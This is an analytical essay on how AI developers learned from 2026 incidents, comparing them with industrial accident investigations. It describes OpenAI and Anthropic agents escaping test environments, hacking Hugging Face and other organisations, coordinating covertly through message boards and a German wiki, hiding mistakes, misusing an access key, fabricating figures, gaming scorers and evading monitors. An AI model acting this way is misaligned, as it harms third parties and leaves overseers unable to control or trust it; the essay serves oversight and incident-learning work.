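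A standard explanation can also mislead. In early 2023 EDF found a much deeper crack at Penly 1, reaching 23 millimetres into a pipe wall 27 millimetres thick. EDF had not considered that line vulnerable, but builders had repaired the weld during construction, so it differed from welds at other reactors built to the same drawings. EDF had to extend its search to other repaired welds, which it could find only from each plant's construction records.

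## OpenAI in 2026: early signs that did not reach the people responding

EDF stopped reactors before it understood why their pipes had cracked. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, was quicker to restart its tests of AI models after an incident in July 2026. Its security staff found an internal software system compromised, repaired it, and let the tests resume two days later. Within a week, models under test had left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Other OpenAI staff had seen signs of the problem in late May, but the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about them or did not know what they meant.

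The tests measured the models' hacking ability. Companies often run evaluations, which test what an AI model can do or tends to do, before release and with some safeguards removed. These models worked as agents, able to use tools and carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. They obtained credentials and some private data from Hugging Face. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected.

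### What each group at OpenAI knew

The timeline comes mostly from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August and a shorter OpenAI account from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The "message board" was a place in an internal system where agents that should have been working separately left notes for each other.

| Date | What staff saw | Who saw it | What they did |
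|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and agents on the internet without permission | An internal team | OpenAI has not said |
| 27 June | Suspicious network activity, which they traced to an evaluation and the message board | On-call responders | Advised that the evaluation could continue |
| 5 July | A crashed system that an intruder had controlled as administrator | Incident responders | Repaired it; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
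| 19 July | Unusual use of internal credentials | Security responders | Stopped the evaluations and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

OpenAI says the July restart happened because the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or why it mattered. But on-call responders had traced suspicious activity to the message board on 27 June, and eight days later their leaders still did not know about it. Better contact between researchers and security staff would not have been enough, because the security staff also lost track of what they had already found.

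OpenAI has not said whether the team told anyone about the May observation, so it is unclear whether the failure was one of reporting or recognition. The failure on 27 June was one of recognition. On 5 July the responders did well to take the system offline, keep its contents as evidence, and tell the software's developer about the flaw the next day. But this was single-loop learning, because they closed the route they had found without working out why agents were looking for such routes. The agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart. The repair had also accidentally wiped the message board, but the agents soon made another.

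The on-call staff had some excuse, because they were monitoring a test of hacking ability and activity that resembled hacking was roughly what they should have expected. The operators at DuPont's Belle plant had a similar problem with an alarm that was usually false. OpenAI has not published how many such alerts its staff handled that month, so it is hard to know how much this one stood out. The decision to restart in July is harder to defend. By then the activity had crashed a company system, and waiting a few days while somebody asked the researchers about it would have done little harm. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, made a similar point in a letter to the company, and his office noted that OpenAI's security systems had flagged the activity twice and that evaluations had continued both times.

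The delay probably also made the models worse, because models in training, unlike physical equipment, can learn from a fault that is left unfixed. The model that did most of the damage was in training while the message board and the unintended internet access existed. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round restrictions, and that this behaviour became more common during at least one training run.

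Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The two companies realised they were investigating the same incident only after the 19 July alert and a comparison of stolen credentials. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part on 21 July, two days after the alert, which was much faster than most of the industrial companies managed.

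The technical report says that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the shorter account says "should have". Neither explains what the staff were thinking, and *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary, objects that the report contains no employee's reasoning. That is a serious gap, since FENOC learned much more after Davis-Besse from asking staff why they had missed the signs than from its first investigation. OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing how it had handled the early signs, and the outside researchers examined the models' behaviour but not the company's response.

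### The monitoring that covered other work

OpenAI's products have several safeguards against this kind of behaviour. Filters block dangerous requests, standing instructions tell the model to stay within its task, and a second model can review risky actions before they happen. OpenAI left these out of the evaluations to measure what the models could do without them. This was reasonable, since results with the filters on would have depended partly on how well the filters worked.

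OpenAI had another safeguard, chain-of-thought monitoring, in which an automated system reads the reasoning a model writes as it works and flags anything worrying. Before July, OpenAI used this on many of its main training runs and on most of the coding that agents did inside the company, but not on these evaluations. The technical report says only that the monitoring effort had concentrated on coding rather than research work.

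That explains how the gap arose but does not justify it. Unlike a filter that blocks actions, a monitor that only alerts staff would not lower the model's score in a test of ability. OpenAI had removed the restraints from some of its most capable models and was watching them less closely than its coding assistants. It already knew how to add monitoring after trouble with a model. In another case, it replayed situations in which a model used inside the company had misbehaved, and found that new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions.

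A similar check on the July evaluations suggested that the current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. I discount this somewhat, because OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and the responders on 27 June had an alert but let the evaluation run. A day or so of warning is also short compared with the roughly six weeks between the first observation in May and the breach.

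Monitoring a model's written reasoning may also become less reliable. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI's tests of its next model, Astra, found that the written reasoning could reveal substantially less about misbehaviour than before.

### The response plan

Before the breach, OpenAI already had procedures for detecting, investigating and reporting incidents, set out in a section of its *Frontier Governance Framework*. In August the company promised to add clearer rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The rule on restarting matters most for the events of July, because OpenAI restarted the evaluations when its incident leaders did not understand what the agents had been doing.

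The most specific new rule covers the most severe alerts, which page staff at any hour. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. This reverses the burden of proof that did so much harm at Babcock & Wilcox and TEPCO.

Some arithmetic shows why it makes sense to pause before anyone is sure. Suppose that pausing an evaluation costs $50,000 and that failing to stop a real breach costs $10 million. (These figures are invented.) A pause is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a real breach is above

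$50,000 ÷ $10,000,000 = 0.5%.

A responder who thinks there is a 2% chance of a breach would be right to call it unlikely, and should still pause.

The rule could have made a difference on 19 July. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the evaluations at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. At 14:43 agents began reading 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's own systems. A pause within half an hour would probably have prevented this. The rule's effect on 27 June is less clear, because the responders that day attributed the alert to a hacking evaluation and might have recorded it as a false positive. OpenAI needs to define "false positive" so that "the model was only trying to pass its test" does not count as one.

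### Has OpenAI carried it out?

The technical report lists its remedies under the heading "Changes made", but it describes many of them as things OpenAI is developing or will do.

| Measure | Position in late August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Shutting down the models involved | Done between 20 and 29 July |
| Monitoring the reasoning of capable models that use tools | Required in training and evaluations |
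| Alerts that page researchers and security staff | In use |
| The 30-minute rule | In use, as an expectation |
| Automatic shutdown if nobody answers | Being built |
| Escalation rules graded by severity | Being developed |
| Deciding who can stop and restart runs | Promised |

The evidence is best for the shutdowns and pauses. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the family of models was shut down, but they then found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July. This is a small example of why it is worth checking the fix, the last of the seven steps.

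OpenAI also paused some training of models it intended to release, moved staff to security and safety work, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Journalist Alex Heath, quoted on the blog thezvi, reported after speaking to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that training of Astra had stopped for two weeks. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company delayed Astra's release. The delay was fairly short, since OpenAI unveiled the model in the first week of September. Still, OpenAI gave up some progress on its main product in a competitive market, which is better evidence of commitment than a new procedure would be.

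There is also some evidence that OpenAI fixed particular faults. According to Mediafax's Romanian report *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, the company repaired a faulty file system that had led agents to share work through a public website, and then turned off live internet access during training.

Almost all of this comes from OpenAI itself. Its board's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review, and the security company CrowdStrike checked key findings about the breach, but neither shows how staff behave when an alert comes in at night. OpenAI could show this with fairly little effort by publishing how many severe alerts it has had, how many led to a pause and how long each pause took to begin. It could also run unannounced drills, though someone outside the company would need to check the results, as the drill records at Texas City showed.

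### The wiki incident

On 4 September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had also taken over DseWiki, a German website for programmers that anyone can edit (republished by NDTV as *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*). The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Starting in May, agents made more than 15,000 edits, in which they exchanged ways to cheat on tasks and avoid detection. About half the accounts had names that suggested a connection with OpenAI. The site's moderator was deleting pages by June.

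Outside researchers, including the head of an AI safety non-profit called Nightingale, discovered the activity in late August. They noticed that it had stopped abruptly after visits to the site from addresses linked to OpenAI, and inferred that staff had found the agents and shut them down. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. Four said that attempts to widen the internal investigation had met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. The sources are anonymous, so these claims remain unsettled.

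OpenAI acknowledged the incident the day after the Reuters story. The Business Times' *OpenAI acknowledges agents’ misuse of German wiki* (2026) reports that the company did not immediately answer questions about what it had known or why it had waited. In a public statement, the company explained why it had treated the two incidents differently. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, OpenAI had handled Hugging Face as a security incident but regarded the wiki as a case of misalignment, meaning that a model acted against its developers' intentions. It considered the wiki case similar to others it had already shared, and added that the AI industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment.

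This argument has some merit. The wiki was nearly abandoned, and filling it with messages did far less harm than breaking into a company. The European code of practice that OpenAI had signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and The Next Web points out that the wiki incident fits neither category cleanly. OpenAI had also described the behaviour in general terms on 26 August, writing that agents had in rare cases left notes for each other in outside systems.

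But the wiki's owner could not tell from a general description who was responsible, and outsiders could not judge the scale from it. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked how the company had failed to notice nearly 20,000 covert messages on public websites over several weeks. Casar and another congressman, Pat Ryan, had asked OpenAI after the July breach whether it knew of similar cases. According to Nolan, Ryan said OpenAI refused to answer.

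The stated reason also suggests why the signs in May did not reach the people responding. If staff called something a security incident, the company assigned responders and notified the victim, but if they called it misalignment, it became a research finding that the company might publish later. An agent that leaves notes where it should not be writing is both, so the people handling each category could assume that the others were responsible for it. OpenAI more or less accepts this in its technical report, which says that such behaviour does not always fit its existing safety or security categories. This is a clear case of Vaughan's structural secrecy. The later silence about the wiki is different, if Reuters' sources are right, because officials knew by then.

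### The disclosure framework and the six incidents

On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* together with six reports. Any employee can now flag a suspected case. Senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether to investigate it further, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes three tracks. OpenAI will take up to six business days to publish a case that is ready for disclosure, up to 12 for one that needs a minor investigation, and longer for one that needs a larger investigation. An employee who thinks a case should be public can appeal to senior leadership if the reviewers disagree.

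Before this, OpenAI's staff could already raise concerns through the Integrity Line, an anonymous telephone and reporting service that the company opened in April 2024. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* forbids retaliation against people who use such channels. But that system mainly suits an employee who suspects a colleague of breaking a law or a policy, and a researcher who notices an odd file in a software system has nobody to accuse. The new channel should suit that researcher better because it leads to people who understand the models.

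The six reports cover a variety of behaviour:

- An unreleased model added instructions to summaries of its own work, including one to ignore messages from developers.
- Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote itself notes about hiding mistakes.
- A model used somebody else's exposed access key without permission and then invented the figures it had failed to find.
- Models uploaded a data file and an image to public websites without asking the user.
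- Agents in separate training tasks exchanged answers through the internal message board, which OpenAI had already described in August.
- Agents working together on a spreadsheet shared it through a public website, although their instructions were to use only local files.

Some of these incidents went undetected or undisclosed for months. OpenAI discovered the misuse of the access key on 25 May, 114 days before it told the public, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. It discovered the upload of the data file on the same day, about seven months after it happened. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that the company admitted its disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" because it often held cases back to publish several together. Even the 12-day track would be a large improvement on these delays.

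OpenAI warned that the reports do not show how often misalignment occurs, although one of them does contain a rate. Mediafax reports that monitors found notes about hiding mistakes or misbehaviour in 2.15% of the summaries they checked from GPT-5.6 Sol's training, compared with 0.27% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra may behave better, but if its reasoning is also harder to read, the monitors may be missing more, and the lower rate would be less reassuring than it looks. Cooke's warning about short lists of incidents applies here too.

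The framework is weakest for the cases that matter most to outsiders. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that the slowest track is for complex cases, particularly those involving other parties, and would have included the Hugging Face incident. The wiki incident might well have gone there too. OpenAI can publish an initial notice before an investigation ends, but the framework also allows delay for security and legal reasons. Delay can be justified, since announcing a flaw before its owner has fixed it would help attackers. A fixed deadline for privately telling the affected party would avoid that problem. Final appeals also stay inside the company, with the same senior leaders whom disclosure would embarrass. At Millstone, the regulator required an outside monitor for this reason.

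More cases have come to light since. TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* cites a Reuters report that investigators had found unauthorised messages from agents on more than ten other websites, most of them closer to spam than to hacking. By 26 September OpenAI had notified over 100 organisations of misaligned agent activity, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). A notice does not necessarily mean a break-in, and Hugging Face was still the most severe case OpenAI had found. Business Standard's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026) reports that OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of data and expected this to take months, so the number of organisations notified may well have grown.

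## Anthropic, outside testers and regulators: learning from another company's incident

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic, a competitor that makes the Claude models, began searching its own test records. It found that Claude models had also entered other organisations' systems during tests of hacking ability, and that nobody had noticed. The earliest case dated from January. Anthropic discovered these cases only because OpenAI had announced its own incident, and few rules required either company to report such incidents to anyone.

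### Searching the records

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff stopped all tests of hacking ability on 23 July, the day the review began. By the next day they had identified three incidents. They reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six that had led to a break-in, four of them at the same organisation. Anthropic began notifying the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. Neither of the two organisations it had reached by then had detected anything.

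Anthropic responded quickly, stopping its tests on the day it found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. By contrast, OpenAI had restarted its tests earlier in July, two days after finding one of its own systems compromised.

Before July, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts, which is a poor way to find something so rare. Suppose that it had read a random 1% of them. (This figure is invented.) With the seven affected runs that it eventually found, the chance of reading even one was

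1 − 0.99⁷ ≈ 7%.

Reading 10% would have raised the chance to 52%, and a reviewer would still have had to recognise what had happened.

The first search also missed a set of tests that had internet access, because the AI agents used to pick out relevant transcripts overlooked them. Staff came across these tests in August while assembling records for an upcoming investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident among them, from January.

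Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, much as EDF had to widen its search for cracked pipes. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents again, which is fairly reassuring, and no others as serious. The Next Web's headline, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, has the order wrong, because Anthropic already knew about all four and was checking for more.

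However, a model that reviews transcripts can overlook the same things as the model that produced them. Anthropic tested some new monitors that read models' written reasoning after the event. These monitors would have missed the most serious of the first three incidents because they accepted the model's claim that its surroundings were simulated.

### The contractor in the middle

All four incidents happened in tests built by Irregular, a company that helps Anthropic test its models. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but the machines were connected. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew of the connection until the review.

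Anthropic wrote the instructions and Irregular supplied the test environment, so each company could see only part of the problem unless it checked the other's work. Either could have tested the connection before a run or read the network logs afterwards. The reactor owners and the NRC had relied on each other in a similar way before the corrosion at Davis-Besse. Anthropic has not said what each company expected the other to do, and other developers would most need to know that to avoid the same misunderstanding.

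A contractor that works for several developers can expose all of them to the same fault. The Next Web calls this a problem in the supply chain for evaluations and cites its earlier reporting of "three breaches, three labs, one vendor". It also mentions that a Meta model hacked a real company during a safety test. A shared contractor is also well placed to warn all its clients, as Babcock & Wilcox and Transocean were. Irregular could not do this before July because it had not noticed the connection. Anthropic has since encouraged other developers to search their records, but it cannot make them do so.

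On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its tests. The AI Incident Database lists agents from both Anthropic and OpenAI in that case. The Institute had deliberately included internet access in the test, so better isolation could have helped only by removing that access.

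METR had a smaller security failure of its own when somebody stole a key it used to access an AI company's models. METR (2026) says it told the company, tightened its rules for staff and contractors, extended its monitoring and worked to get rid of "noise" alerts. Reducing these alerts is sensible, given what frequent false alarms did at DuPont's Belle plant.

### What Anthropic had overlooked

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which Anthropic published a month after its first account, described several weaknesses. The tests had depended largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. If that configuration was wrong, nothing else was likely to stop a model.

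A rough calculation shows how much extra layers can help. Suppose that one run in 1,000 is wrongly connected to the internet, that a check beforehand catches nine in ten of these, and that a live monitor catches nine in ten of the rest. (These figures are invented.) Over 141,000 runs, the number that get through falls from 141 to

141 × 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 1.4.

This assumes that the layers fail independently, but they can fail together if the same misleading statement, such as "this model has no internet access", makes both the person checking and the monitor less likely to flag a problem.

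In April Anthropic had started a company-wide security drive. It moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, paused most new product features and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. But the drive left out evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. OpenAI's monitoring had a similar gap, so both companies were watching models least closely where they had removed the most safeguards. One likely reason is that a test full of fictional companies looks harmless.

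Reviewers had also dismissed valid warnings about training. Anthropic trains models partly by giving them tasks and rewarding success, and a badly designed task can reward cheating. Automated monitors flagged such tasks, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives, so the faulty tasks stayed in use. By the spring, staff were creating tasks faster than the company could vet them. Anthropic froze changes for about a month from April, flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use, and reinstated those only after fixing them. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

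In the same period Anthropic found that it had accidentally trained models on their own written reasoning in a fraction of its training runs. Developers try to avoid this because it may teach a model to write acceptable reasoning without changing its behaviour, much as a bonus for low injury figures can discourage reporting without making work safer. Anthropic traced the error to several misconfigurations, so fixing one would not have prevented a recurrence. The company rebuilt the system and added safeguards, though it says only that they reduce the risk.

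After the July incidents, Anthropic made several more changes:

- A live monitor now blocks attempts to leave a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.
- Higher-risk internal tests of hacking ability run in stronger isolation.
- Outside testers that use models with reduced safeguards must verify the environment before every evaluation and monitor each run as it happens.
- Testers must confirm that a task can be solved, because agents facing an impossible task tend to look for other ways to succeed.
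- Instructions have to state what is off limits as an order, such as "You should not access the internet", and not as a claim about the environment.

The last rule is easy to follow and well designed. An order to the model still applies if somebody leaves a connection open by mistake, whereas a claim that there is no connection becomes false and may mislead it. Anthropic has resumed its tests under these rules and says it has asked every outside tester concerned to commit to them. But a commitment does not show that a tester will check the connection on a busy day, just as DuPont's written standards did not show that staff at La Porte would follow them.

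Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company told Congress much the same in a letter and later walked it back. In September Anthropic said it had put too much trust in what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now thinks the models tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and were too willing to do harm to finish a task. The July diagnosis would have supported only better containment, but the revised one also led Anthropic to examine its training, as FENOC's second inquiry after Davis-Besse led it to examine its management.

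Better containment is the more dependable fix for now. In a simulated version of the test, the model from the most serious incident did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, while two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. Anthropic warns that these rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give, because the system running the simulation tries to provoke bad behaviour.

### Six days at OpenAI

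Anthropic and OpenAI both investigated themselves and asked METR to look at what had happened. At OpenAI, two METR staff worked with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the three investigators agreed seven questions with OpenAI, covering which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did and why, whether they hid it, whether they worked together, and whether the test had contributed to what happened.

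OpenAI had requested the question about the test. The question could draw attention away from the company's models, but it also produced a useful answer. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks cannot be solved in the intended way, and impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat. Anthropic's rule about solvable tasks addresses this problem.

OpenAI first planned for two days on its premises, then twice invited the visiting researchers back, making six days in all. They say both return visits greatly deepened their understanding and led them to revise the report, so two days were evidently too few. They took no payment. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, fairly in-depth access to nine of its own researchers, and free use of a model for analysis, which they value at about $400,000. OpenAI could redact any information that was not public, but the visiting researchers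 could say whether an important redaction remained unexplained.

The investigation's main limit was its scope. It concentrated on 7–13 July and left out the earlier signs in training, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, and the company's response. The researchers could therefore explain the models' behaviour in detail, but not why staff who had seen warnings let the tests continue. Like METR, the Chemical Safety Board cannot punish companies, but it decided for itself to examine BP's budgets and board after Texas City.

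The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* criticises OpenAI for dictating these terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee quoted there, complains that there is no oversight or licensing of such companies. But OpenAI was not obliged to let anybody in, and Wijk and colleagues thought the exercise set an excellent precedent for outside investigations. Both views seem right to me. A company deserves some credit for volunteering its records, but it shouldn't decide which of its decisions outsiders can question.

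The researchers also had too much material to read in six days, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, to read it. It often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and Wijk told reporters that it was "very credulous". The researchers could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately. They checked a sample by hand, which helped, but an outside investigator who needs the company's own model to understand the evidence is less independent than the terms suggest.

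### What METR wants, and what Anthropic agreed to

METR had asked for something more thorough. It wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. An investigation would establish what happened, whether the model would have done worse in other circumstances, which parts of its training produced the behaviour, and whether the planned fix would address the cause. METR expects this to take weeks or months. The most thorough version would include retraining a model without some of the data to see whether the behaviour disappears.

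| What METR wants | At OpenAI, July–August | At Anthropic, from September |
|---|---|---|
| To run the models involved | Not the main one | Under discussion in July |
| Full transcripts | About 1,300, found by OpenAI's searches | Wide access, including other periods |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers | Staff may share confidential information |
| Causes in training | Outside the agreed scope | Not specified in Anthropic's announcement |
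| Weeks or months | Six days | Eight weeks, which both can agree to extend |

The industry had some warning that such incidents were likely. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report, published in May, documented 44 incidents in which agents had acted against their users' intentions, some of which involved escapes from test environments, according to The Decoder. Any of these companies could have responded by checking whether its tests were properly sealed. But Anthropic's first break-in had already happened by then, and it is hard to tell from a list of 44 incidents which one will matter most.

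Anthropic announced its agreement with METR in September. Eight weeks later was early November, but no findings about the four incidents seem to have appeared by early December. METR published a report on Anthropic on 5 November, but this was a separate study of how much AI was accelerating the company's research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could describe its estimates.

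A Reuters story in the Indian Express, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, cites two people who said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over evaluators' reports, although both had publicly endorsed editorial independence the month before. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said that it did not seek approval over whole reports. Older terms could be strict. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review for METR, though it made no redactions and they did not change their conclusions.

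On 15 October Anthropic announced better terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The METR staff cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can object to a redaction in public. Newer evaluators get less access and still need approval to publish.

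METR takes no payment for its work, so in one respect it is more independent than the monitor at Millstone, which the utility paid. But the NRC required that monitor, whereas Anthropic chose METR. METR also needs the companies' cooperation for future work, which gives it some reason to avoid offending them. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, part of the consultancy Accenture, has a more obvious conflict of interest. Anthropic funds the work, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

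### What companies have to report

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Its code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets the deadlines. California's SB 53 came into force in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to follow in January 2027.

| Rules | What a developer must report | Deadline |
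|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| | Serious cybersecurity breaches | 5 days |
| | Deaths | 10 days |
| | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California | Death or injury from loss of control of a model or from tampering with it; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
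| New York | Broadly similar incidents | 72 hours |

None of the 2026 incidents is known to have injured anybody, so most of California's categories did not apply. The deception category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face incident probably fell outside this category too, because the researchers found that the agents that falsified parts of their records were trying to fool an automated scorer.

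The European rules are broader. The Hugging Face break-in looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, and Anthropic's four incidents might count too, depending on how serious a breach has to be. The takeover of the German wiki by OpenAI's agents doesn't fit any of the categories well.

A legal reporting threshold based on injury excludes near misses, which let high-hazard industries learn with the least harm. Nobody was hurt at Davis-Besse in 1977 or 2002, but American nuclear plants have to report many such events to the NRC. If they had reported only deaths and injuries, the NRC would have had almost nothing to pass on.

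The Next Web points out a second gap, which is that these duties start when a company learns of an incident. Anthropic's first break-in happened in January, but even the two-day deadline would not have started until staff found it in August. A company that never searches its records has nothing to report, so the rule gives it little reason to look. Requiring developers to keep records of tests and monitor them would help more than shortening the deadlines.

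By December 2026, the companies had made more promises, but US law had changed little. Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers signed an accord at the White House that commits them to outside auditors or evaluators, though Tom's Guide stresses that outside evaluation remains voluntary. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into the industry. METR's president described the incidents to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, wants mandatory reporting and is co-sponsoring the FRONTIER Act, a bill on independent oversight. A leaked rival draft from Anthropic would have replaced a significant part of state law.

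OpenAI has asked Congress to require prompt written notice whenever a model circumvents security controls. The requirement would cover the Hugging Face incident, in which models broke out of a sealed environment. It less clearly covers Anthropic's four incidents, because those models reached the internet through a connection somebody had left open. But they did get past the security of the organisations they broke into, so Congress would have to specify whose controls count.

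## How far the industrial findings apply to AI developers

BP's refineries were clearly separate sites, but it is less obvious what counts as a site at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The same model may be in training, under test, on sale to customers and at work on the company's own code within a few months. A useful test is whether a fault can continue in one part of the company after staff have fixed it in another. This works better than going by building, because a lesson can fail to reach a team on the same floor. By this test, a developer's sites are its training runs, evaluations and products, the AI tools its staff use, and the outside companies that test its models.

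The incidents of 2026 fit this division, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both protected their evaluations less well than their other work. AI developers' sites are much shorter-lived than refineries, which run for decades. One training run ends and another begins with a new model, so a developer has to apply lessons to sites that did not exist when it learned them.

### The seven steps at an AI developer

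| Step | Industrial finding | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Staff kept quiet from fear, or because nobody acted on reports | In part |
| Recognising the hazard | This step failed first in half of the twelve cases | Yes |
| Investigating | Teams stopped at the broken part or the operator | In part |
| Fixing the cause | Managers put off repairs that cost money or production | In part |
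| Sending the lesson | Much of the knowledge was tied to local equipment | Between companies, yes; within one, much less |
| Applying it | Staff thought their own site was different | Yes, except for identical copies of a model |
| Checking the change | Companies checked the paperwork, if anything | Yes, and the checks go out of date sooner |

Failing to report an incident does less damage at an AI developer, because the company can keep a full record of what its agents did. Nobody reported Anthropic's first break-in, in January 2026, but staff could still find it in the transcripts in August. A chemical plant has no such record of a hose that nearly burst. But agent transcripts do not record employees' concerns. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored employees' concerns about cybersecurity months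 before the Hugging Face break-in. According to emails the newspaper saw, executives had called for faster testing, which went ahead without appropriate security checks.

Recognising an incident is at least as hard for AI developers as it is in industry. An engineer knows that a distillation tower should not fill to the top, even if no harm follows. AI developers have no such baseline, and Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. One team can therefore treat as an interesting result what another would call a near miss. The number of incidents is also large. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which agents had gone beyond acceptable bounds.

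Vague definitions also let a company decide that it has nothing to report. Wei and Heim describe American state laws that excused companies from reporting thefts of encrypted data. Companies did not report these thefts even when the thieves had taken the key too. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

Investigators of AI incidents have one large advantage, which is that they can put a model back into a copy of the situation as often as they like. If a behaviour does not appear in 3,000 runs, they can be about 95% confident that it happens less than once in 1,000, because

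0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

AI developers can test a model thousands of times in a copy of the same situation, which an industrial plant cannot do. The tower at Texas City restarted 19 times in five years, and at that rate 3,000 restarts would have taken almost 800 years. However, the copy has to resemble the real situation, and a model may behave differently if the test looks like a simulation. Repeated tests also measure how often a model misbehaves without explaining why.

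Some causes are easier for a developer to fix than others. Closing an unintended internet connection is much like replacing a valve. A tendency to cheat on impossible tasks is harder to remove, because it has no single location in the model. Wei and Heim note that developers can often patch a security flaw but may find it harder to correct unsafe behaviour in the model itself. Retraining is expensive, which gives managers a reason to add a new rule instead, as in industry.

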